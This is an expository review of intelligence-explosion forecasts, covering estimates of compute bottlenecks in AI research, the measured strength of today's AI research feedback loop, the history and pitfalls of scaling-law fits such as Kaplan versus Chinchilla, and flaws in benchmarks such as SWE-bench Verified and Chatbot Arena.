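Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution from AI companies themselves. They collected wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. A company that minimises its costs will buy more compute per researcher as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. With w for wages and c for the price of compute,

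ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/c) + constant,

so the slope of a line through the data gives σ.

This estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. They then assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. This changes the second input to K/T, the number of full-size training runs that the research compute would allow, where T is the compute used to train the company's frontier models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity of zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises.

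The answer reverses because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose compute falls to a tenth of its old price relative to wages, and companies buy 100 times as much of it per researcher. A 10-fold change in relative price has produced a 100-fold change in quantity, so σ is 2 and compute looks like a substitute for researchers. Suppose also that the largest training run has grown 1,000-fold over the same period. An experiment of that size now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the same compute purchases let each researcher run only a tenth as many. Measured in these experiments, a 100-fold change in price has produced a 10-fold change in quantity, so σ is 0.5 and compute looks like a complement.

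Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Other estimates for OpenAI in the same year put experiments at about 90% of its research and training compute. The error would not affect σ if the assumed ratio was always wrong by the same factor, but it would if the true ratio drifted over the decade. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

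### Replies to the compute objection

Davidson expects ρ to be closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists estimated ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion could multiply that ratio by thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Fast AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks.

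The manufacturing figures also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in their ability. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That is a larger speed-up than unlimited labour could produce at ρ = −0.4, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

He also argues that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling A lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments on the same chips, both inputs grow with A, p returns to 1 and the maximum disappears, whatever the value of ρ. This argument holds for experiments on models of a fixed capability, but not if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, because the company will use the same efficiency gains to make those models more capable. The two Whitfill and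 Wu estimates differ on this point.

Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell. If they had been the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is evidence against an elasticity near zero, but it doesn't rule out a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers was also rising and may have compensated. He adds that prompting, short fine-tuning runs and better tools need little compute, and that one route to better AI without a bottleneck would be enough.

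He concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, mostly because he finds lower values implausible. A ρ of −0.3 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about tenfold. The range therefore depends on intuitions about what unlimited talent could do with a fixed set of chips. Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. That is about 17 doublings, or one every 22 days on average.

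When Epoch argued from manufacturing, it conceded that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, written for Epoch, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue for collecting new evidence. The best test would be for a company to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

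A test that only doubled the staff would reveal little about ρ. With equal weights, doubling labour makes research 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 1.38 times as fast if it is −0.4, and no company could measure its progress that precisely. With 1,000 times the labour, research would be 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 4.9 times as fast if it is −0.4. AI agents are the only researchers a company could plausibly add in such numbers, and an experiment with them would also have to separate the effect of scarce compute from the effect of the agents' weaknesses.

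### The strength of the loop today

Companies already use AI systems in research, so economists can try to measure the feedback before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues do this using Epoch's capability index. They assume that a gain in software efficiency raises the index as much as an equal increase in training compute. Under this assumption, tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points.

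Their estimate of r is 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Acceleration therefore requires that tripling efficiency also triple research effort, which means about 15% more effort for every point on the index (continuously compounded). Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI assistance in engineering. Anthropic staff later reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so p in the notation above is 0.56. Since r is 1, r × p is also 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration would need. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

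Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, because it is self-reported and measures the speed of human tasks, which are only one input to research. They also think the feedback is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8, each of those would have been worth 17%, which is above the threshold.

The result is just as sensitive to the rate of software progress. The tripling is one estimate for the initial training of language models. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of a tenfold gain per year, which includes later stages of training. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, r rises to 2.1 and r × p to about 1.2, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

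In a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, the technologist and writer Naam calculates that today's loop is roughly 10 to 20% as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' formula would give the same result if AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times. Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, where models needed human help far more often than benchmark results would suggest. He expects AI systems to improve themselves autonomously at some point, but doubts that this will lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

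Rapid progress would not prove either side right. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a threshold much like r × p = 1 and shows that more chips or more staff can speed up progress without bringing a laboratory any closer to it. The loop can also cross the threshold before anyone notices, because the acceleration is slow at first. Measurements at a single company could miss part of the loop. For example, if each of two laboratories has a feedback strength of 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined feedback strength is 1.1, which is above the threshold.

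### Why the forecasts differ

Forethought and the sceptics disagree in large part because they consider different stages of automation. Eth and Davidson assume that AI systems already do all the research, which sets p to 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate p while people still do much of the work. A loop strength of 0.56 today is therefore compatible with an r above 1 after full automation. If p stopped rising as AI systems took over more tasks, that would count against Forethought's view.

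Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that p could stall for a reason Eth and Davidson's toy model leaves out. That model treats AI labour as a number of researchers, so enough copies of a weak system can replace a strong one. By the same logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI systems can do and tasks they cannot. More efficient software adds labour only to the first kind, and people still have to do the rest. With his value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, automating half the tasks could make research at most about 6 times as productive, however much AI labour was available. Automating 90% would raise the maximum to about 370 times.

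An explosion in this model needs both capability and efficiency progress to be fast enough, and each has its own version of r. From trends in the time horizon, Tadepalli estimates an r of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). For efficiency he estimates 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both were fast enough in 49% of his simulations. This never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% does not account for limits on experiment and training compute, the strongest objection to a software explosion, because his model leaves them out.

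Forecasters also make different assumptions about the length of a cycle. A better algorithm adds to research effort only once it is part of a working system, which may take months to train. In Burtsev's model, an extra gain can grow by at most the loop's strength in each development cycle. With a strength of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it grows at most 1.5-fold every six months, however much research the laboratory does. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth towards infinity is possible only if the time around the loop quickly approaches zero. Eth and Davidson think companies could shorten their training runs, for example by using a 30-fold efficiency gain to make runs three times shorter and still have a factor of ten left for better models.

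Finally, nobody expects the stock of chips to stay fixed. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues show that these effects strengthen the loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds AI improvements to chip design and chip production, and considers acceleration very likely eventually if AI takes over software, chip design and chip production. Progress could therefore accelerate even if the software loop stayed too weak on its own, but building chip factories takes longer than training models.

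### What efficiency measures

Forecasters often use "efficiency" for different quantities. The threshold r > 1 depends on how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run, while most of the data concern the compute needed to train a model to a fixed score. Eth and Davidson's image recognition figure, for instance, comes from the fall in compute needed to train a classifier, which is weak evidence of how much compute a research agent needs to run. They acknowledge the mismatch and assume that the two kinds of efficiency improve at similar rates.

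Cunningham and colleagues define efficiency through training compute too. One of their measures, the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A laboratory could keep improving on that target without getting better at training frontier models. To estimate p they also need the capability index, so faults in the index's benchmarks affect their result. Tadepalli takes his efficiency figure from published fixed-task estimates, which differ by a factor of ten, and his capability figure from METR's task suite. Whitfill and Wu observe only prices and purchases, so they avoid this problem but can't estimate r.

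Since r is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort, an error in measured efficiency growth changes r by the same proportion. If a third of the measured growth in image recognition efficiency failed to carry over to useful systems, r would fall from 1.4 to 0.93, and the model would predict slowing progress instead of an explosion. The metric could also understate growth, because measuring efficiency at a fixed score leaves out abilities that earlier models lacked.

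Software progress may also stall on fixed hardware if algorithmic gains depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by about 2.5-fold a year for large models and 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme formula in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms. Better algorithms raise capability while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, they add nothing until the company gets more chips. Forecasters who fitted the usual formula, capability = A × T, to past data would see steady software progress and wrongly expect it to continue on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading, that researchers may have concentrated on large models because compute was growing, and that a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might look for algorithms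 that suit smaller runs.

The average can also hide a part that AI cannot improve. If AI systems can optimise only one of two training stages that use equal resources, then by Amdahl's law they can at most double overall efficiency before progress stops. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, with the largest gains where researchers can easily check an improvement. They also distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. A could therefore accelerate for years while AI systems improved little at work whose results are hard to check.

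## The record of scaling-law fits

Growth models are built on the assumption that extra training compute improves a model by a predictable amount, and the evidence for this comes from scaling laws. These laws bear on two of the five premises: that gains in small models carry over to large ones, and that past gains follow a trend that forecasters can extend. Researchers have fitted such laws since at least 2001, when Banko and Brill reported that a language program's errors fell as a power of the amount of training data. The laws that now guide large training runs date from 2020, and the most influential ones have needed correction.

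### How researchers fit a scaling law

A laboratory first fixes a recipe, meaning a set of rules that gives the architecture, data mixture and training settings for a model of any size. It then trains a "ladder" of models with that recipe, often from tens of millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) up to about a billion, and measures each model's validation loss. Finally, it fits a curve to the results. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the most widely used form is

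L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The constant E is the *loss floor*, the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text.

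A computer has to search for the best values of the five constants, because no formula gives them. For each run, it compares the logarithm of the predicted loss with the logarithm of the measured one. The usual method squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few failed runs don't dominate the fit. The search starts from a grid of initial guesses (4,500 in the best-known case), improves each guess step by step and keeps the best result. The researchers then put a larger N and D into the formula to forecast the loss.

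The floor has a large effect on that forecast. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a 2026 paper on training methods, surveys earlier fits and finds that in nearly all those without a floor, the loss falls as about C^−0.05, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute then cuts the loss by 11% at any scale. With one published set of constants that includes a floor, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 10% for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, but by only 3.5% for one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The two curves look similar for small models, which are the ones researchers can afford to train. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, warns that an error in the floor also distorts the exponents, and recommends checking the law against larger runs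 that were not used in the fit.

### Kaplan against Hoffmann

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used scaling laws to work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. According to the survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, they studied models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. Their formula had no floor and combined the two inputs differently:

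L(N, D) = (A/N^(a/b) + B/D)^b.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the compute used for training. By this rule, a laboratory with 100 times the compute should train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in 2022. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. A laboratory with 100 times the compute should use 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data. They used this result to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 1.7.

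*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) traced the disagreement to details of the experiments. Porian and colleagues first recreated Kaplan's conditions and got a curve close to one of Kaplan's. They then changed the conditions until the result matched Hoffmann's, and found that three differences explained the gap.

One cause was the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. In the recreated experiments it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. A model with 50 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would have finished after 1 billion tokens, before the warmup ended. At small budgets, this favoured even smaller models, which could train on more tokens with the same compute and so get past the warmup. The best model size therefore seemed to grow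 faster with compute than it really did.

Kaplan's team also left out the last layer when counting parameters and compute. In a small model with a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that layer has about 26 million parameters, which may be more than half of the total. In a very large model the share is tiny. The omission therefore made small models look smaller than they were, which again exaggerated the growth. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), attribute much of the disagreement to a closely related choice, counting only the parameters outside the embedding layers, which convert tokens into numbers. The third difference concerned optimiser settings. The best settings change with model size, so those that suit one size handicap another.

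Another team reproduced Kaplan's curve four years later, so it was not a statistical accident. The curve described how models behave under a training recipe that put some model sizes at a disadvantage. The quality of the fit could not have revealed this, because every run used to fit the curve shared that recipe.

### Errors in one of Hoffmann's fits

Hoffmann's team used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens. Two methods gave roughly equal growth for both, but the third, which used the five-constant formula, did not. At Chinchilla's budget, it implied about 70 tokens per parameter instead of the 20 that the team used.

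Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the third estimate. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a figure in Hoffmann's paper. Each dot's position gave a run's model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, dropped five outliers and refitted the formula.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes in the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, and one of that paper's lead authors confirmed the second. First, Hoffmann's team rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Second, the team averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the optimiser stopped before it reached the best fit. The optimiser also stopped early when the team estimated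 the uncertainty of the fit, which produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

Hoffmann's unrounded constants and the refitted ones give these two formulas:

Hoffmann: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Refit: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

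Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). For these values, Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 ≈ 1.921, and the refit gives 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.974. The table also includes a model inside the range of the original experiments and one with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens | Hoffmann | Refit | Difference |
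|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 | under 0.001 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.750 | 1.848 | 0.098 |

The formulas predict almost the same loss for the small model. At Chinchilla's size, which is already beyond the runs used for the fit, they differ by less than 3%. At the largest size the gap is nearly twice as large, and Hoffmann's formula predicts over a third more improvement over Chinchilla than the refit does. Its forecast of 1.750 is also below the refit's floor of 1.817, so if the refit is right, no amount of compute would bring this recipe to that loss.

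The refit recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two estimates, so correcting the error strengthened the practical advice. Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), altered the original analysis in several ways and also found that the advice held. The best split between parameters and data is evidently easier to estimate than the loss of a model trained with 10,000 times as much compute.

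### Forecasts made in advance

A forecast made before the result is known is a much stricter test than a good fit to existing results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one. The company fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, which relates loss L to training compute C, to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the formula, without any partial results, to predict the model's final loss on a set of the company's own code that was not in the training data. The prediction was highly accurate. This is the longest successful extrapolation on record for a frontier model, though it rests on OpenAI's own account, and companies have little reason to publish forecasts that failed.

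The Marin project, which develops language models in public, has since run a more open test. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one model in its 2026 Delphi family, reports that the team registered a forecast in advance for the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 1/300 of the compute of that training run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Under the refitted formula above, a 300-fold increase in compute up to that size would lower the loss by about 0.39, and 0.2% of the final loss is about 0.004. If Delphi behaves similarly, the team's error was about 1% of the improvement it was trying to predict.

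Both successes depended on a carefully controlled recipe. For instance, Delphi's rules set the learning rate for each training length so that the large model would be tuned as well as the small ones. Kaplan's experiments lacked this kind of control.

### How much a good fit leaves open

The same ladder of small models can support very different extrapolations. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the five-constant formula in the standard way to four published ladders, including Delphi and the recovered Chinchilla runs, then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each ladder, the estimates of how much compute a model would need to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. They searched for the extreme cases by trial, so the true range could be wider.

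Part of this spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum, but better optimisation would not remove all of it. On an artificial ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits whose errors were provably within 1% of the best possible but whose compute estimates differed by a factor of 75. This happens because a change in one constant can offset a change in another. A lower floor with a slower decline looks much like a higher floor with a faster decline until the models are large enough to approach the floor. They propose reporting the whole range of predictions from near-optimal fits, and provide an algorithm that can guarantee the limits of that range, though the guarantee still takes too much computation for five-constant laws at the precision required.

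Forecasts of loss can be accurate despite such wide disagreement about compute, because the loss curve flattens as compute grows. Under the refitted formula, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 1% takes about twice its training compute. For a model with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and training tokens, the same percentage reduction takes about 190 times that model's own compute. A 1% error in predicted loss is harmless if a company only wants to check that its training run is on course, but it matters far more in growth models, which measure efficiency in compute.

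Standard error bars can understate the uncertainty in extrapolations. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* simulated a series of models of increasing scale and calculated 95% intervals for larger scales. The intervals covered the held-out results only 61% of the time. The calculation assumes that the chosen formula is correct, and an incorrect formula causes the largest errors when it is extrapolated.

The choice of formula is itself uncertain. Videau and colleagues, in *Skaling* (2026), combine Hoffmann's formula with Kaplan's by raising the sum of the two shrinking terms to a further power k:

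L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

If k is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. Leaving k free also changes the other fitted constants, and the recommended number of tokens per parameter differs more from Hoffmann's as compute grows, reaching a factor of 100 at frontier scale. Schaeffer and colleagues tested changes to Hoffmann's own analysis, so their reassuring result does not rule out a different formula.

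Researchers also make many smaller choices and often leave them out of their papers. Of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fitted a quantified law, but only 28 described how they fitted it and only 19 provided analysis code. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points used fewer than 50. Only 13 papers trained any model beyond 2 billion parameters, and most of the papers surveyed reported no meaningful check of the law.

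Li and colleagues then varied these choices on three sets of training runs. Removing the largest models from one set greatly changed the recommended amount of data. Restricting it to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a recommendation below 18 for large budgets, while restricting it to runs with at least 22 gave one above 22. A team that explores only the region where it expects the best ratio may therefore confirm its own guess. Starting values also mattered. On the recovered Chinchilla data, a search that began from Hoffmann's published constants ended almost where it started, even though a search of the full grid found a better fit.

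### From loss to task scores

Loss tracks capability well among models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research with small models, cites evidence that such models have similar capabilities when their losses are equal, even if they differ in size, architecture, training settings or how they split text into tokens. This supports using loss to choose an architecture. Loss is less useful for choosing training data, which is one of the main ways to improve a model.

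Even when equal loss means equal capability, nobody knows in advance how capability will change as the loss falls further. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scoring rule causes much of the difficulty. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 60%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A rule that gives credit for partly correct answers shows smoother progress. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that choosing the metric carefully removes some, but not all, of the irregularity.

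Multiple-choice tests add another complication because the score also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the three wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20%, so it picks the right answer. If a larger model gives the right answer 40% but one of the wrong ones 45%, it gets the question wrong, although its loss on the right answer is lower. To predict the score, researchers would also have to predict how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

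Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, measured how often a simple relationship between loss and task score holds. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

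The data used to measure the loss also affected the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, both groups of models followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4, but C4 looked like the better training data when they measured it on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching between these measures reversed which training data looked better.

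Some apparent irregularity comes from studying too narrow a range of models. Scores on the reading test BoolQ showed no trend with loss in one of the two projects that Lourie and colleagues compared, but did in the other, whose models covered a wider range. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scaled smoothly in one project but erratically in the other, which used fewer answer choices, among other differences. The 39% therefore describes one collection of tasks and models, and a laboratory that designs its tests for the purpose might do better. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods could make such forecasts more reliable, much as training neural networks went from notoriously difficult to routine.

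In one such method, the Marin team first predicts a "soft" score, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, and then uses results from other developers' models to convert it into accuracy. In the Delphi family, accuracy stays near chance in models trained with less than about 10^21 operations, while the soft score is already improving. The method requires stronger models in which the relationship between the two scores is known, so it can't be used to forecast abilities that no existing model has.

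### Reinforcement learning and the cost of answers

The laws so far describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Performance is usually measured as the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 100%, so the power law used for pretraining loss is not a natural fit.

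*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits S-shaped curves instead, based on experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). A change to the training method can raise the curve's ceiling or let the model reach the same ceiling with less compute. The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. Later results stayed close to the curve extrapolated from earlier ones, and scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition outside the training data, also rose steadily.

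Early results can leave the ceiling very uncertain. In a curve of the form R = M/(1 + H/C), R is the share of problems solved after compute C, M is the ceiling, and H is the compute at which the model gets halfway there. A curve with M = 60% and H = 10 gives 5.5% after one unit of compute, and one with M = 80% and H = 13.3 gives 5.6%. After 100 units, they give 55% and 71%. ScaleRL's success shows that researchers can forecast the rest of a long run once it is well under way, which is a more modest achievement than forecasting a much larger model from small ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

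Other studies do forecast across model sizes, but over short distances. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained models on mathematics problems, fitted a law to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and used it to predict the performance of a 72-billion-parameter model. That model is only 2.25 times as large as the largest in the fit. Larger models learned more from the same amount of compute, so the law's slope has to change with model size.

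*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses small runs to work out how the best training settings change with compute, then fits laws for the best model size and for performance. It tests each law separately at 10 times the compute. At 100 times, a full comparison would take too much compute, so the researchers train one model with the recommended size and settings and compare its performance with the forecast. This run can show that the forecast was accurate, but not that the recommended settings were the best, because no others were tried at that scale. Kaplan's work shows that a forecast can be accurate even when the recommended settings are not the best.

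Companies also have to consider inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers questions. Hoffmann's split minimises only the compute used in training. Under the refitted formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match its loss by training on about 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30% more compute, but each answer would take about half as much, so a company with many users would prefer the smaller model. Marin makes the same point about its own recipe, which also aims to minimise training compute. The best design therefore depends on how much people will use the model, which no scaling law for the loss can predict. The loss also doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning for longer before it answers.

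### Forecasts for a fixed recipe

The most successful forecasts all extended a recipe that someone had already found. The move from Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's shows what this leaves out. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses the gain as a compute multiplier,

M(C) = C/C′,

where C is the compute spent under Kaplan's split and C′ is the compute that Hoffmann's split would need for the same loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this multiplier is about 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and about 4 for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Both calculations assume that Hoffmann's law is correct. On that assumption, a laboratory following Kaplan's advice at PaLM's scale wasted three quarters of its compute, and it could have extended Kaplan's curve as far as it liked without noticing.

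Researchers found the improvement by questioning the experiments that the curve was fitted to. A new recipe changes the constants in the formula, and sometimes the formula itself, and the old constants can't be used to predict when this will happen or how large the change will be. Li and colleagues cite conflicting evidence even on the usual effect of a better architecture. One study found that it only shifts the loss floor, while another suggested that it can matter more.

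Scaling laws can still help to choose between recipes that already exist. A laboratory can train a short ladder of models for each candidate and compare the extrapolated curves, which is safer than comparing two small models when some methods gain more at large scale than others. But the uncertainty in the extrapolation can be larger than the gain from the better recipe. Equally good fits to one ladder, extrapolated to 300 times its range, can differ by a factor of 14 or more in compute, while the change from Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's gained at most a factor of about 4. Some of the error would presumably cancel if both ladders used the same data and settings, and a shorter extrapolation would have less error.

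A scaling law is not enough to forecast AI progress, because it has variables for parameters and tokens but none for the date or the number of researchers. A forecaster must also make assumptions about how fast budgets will grow and how often new training recipes will appear, usually by extending trends over time. Automated research mainly affects the second assumption. An AI system could already do much of the work of fitting scaling laws, which consists of training a series of increasingly large models, minimising the error of the fit and checking the result against a larger run. To speed up progress beyond what more compute would bring anyway, it would also have to find new training recipes.

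## The record of benchmark gains and of forecasts made from them

A forecaster might predict what AI systems will be able to do in 2028 by extending the trend in a benchmark score. Scores on most popular benchmarks have risen, often faster than experts expected, but few benchmarks last long enough to give a useful trend.

### Why one benchmark makes a poor trend line

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians. In July 2025, when it had 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the test saturated. Scores cannot exceed 100%, but a straight line through these two would do so within a fortnight of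 the second. A model far better at mathematics than Astra would also get almost the same score.

The two scores also come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has only 43 problems. The corrections can't account for a rise of more than 90 points, but they could easily change the ranking of two models a few points apart.

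Errors in a benchmark can also lower the highest score a model could reach without cheating. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real software problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. When OpenAI released it in August 2024, the best result with GPT-4o was 33%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 81% in November 2025. OpenAI then audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would therefore score at most about 84%.

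The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorised the original fix may pass a faulty test that rejects other correct answers, so part of any score above 84% could come from memorisation. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

Selective publication can inflate ratings on Chatbot Arena. The site ranks models by the votes of visitors, who see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If each rating had a random error of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 equally good models would be rated about 20 points too high.

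Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Companies can train on this data, which makes their models better at the kind of question visitors ask. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said any developer could submit models for private testing. Even so, if companies test more versions each year, the top score can rise even if the models don't improve.

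### Forecasting the next record

When each series of records is short, a forecaster can pool many of them. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, developed a method for this using speedrunning, a hobby in which players compete to finish a computer game in the shortest time and often break records. The data covered 1,731 world records in 25 categories, whereas the machine learning benchmark with the most records had only 14.

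In speedrunning, the gain from one record to the next shrinks as a power of the number of records so far. If R_t is the t-th record time, the typical gain is

ln(R_t/R_(t+1)) = e^α · t^β,

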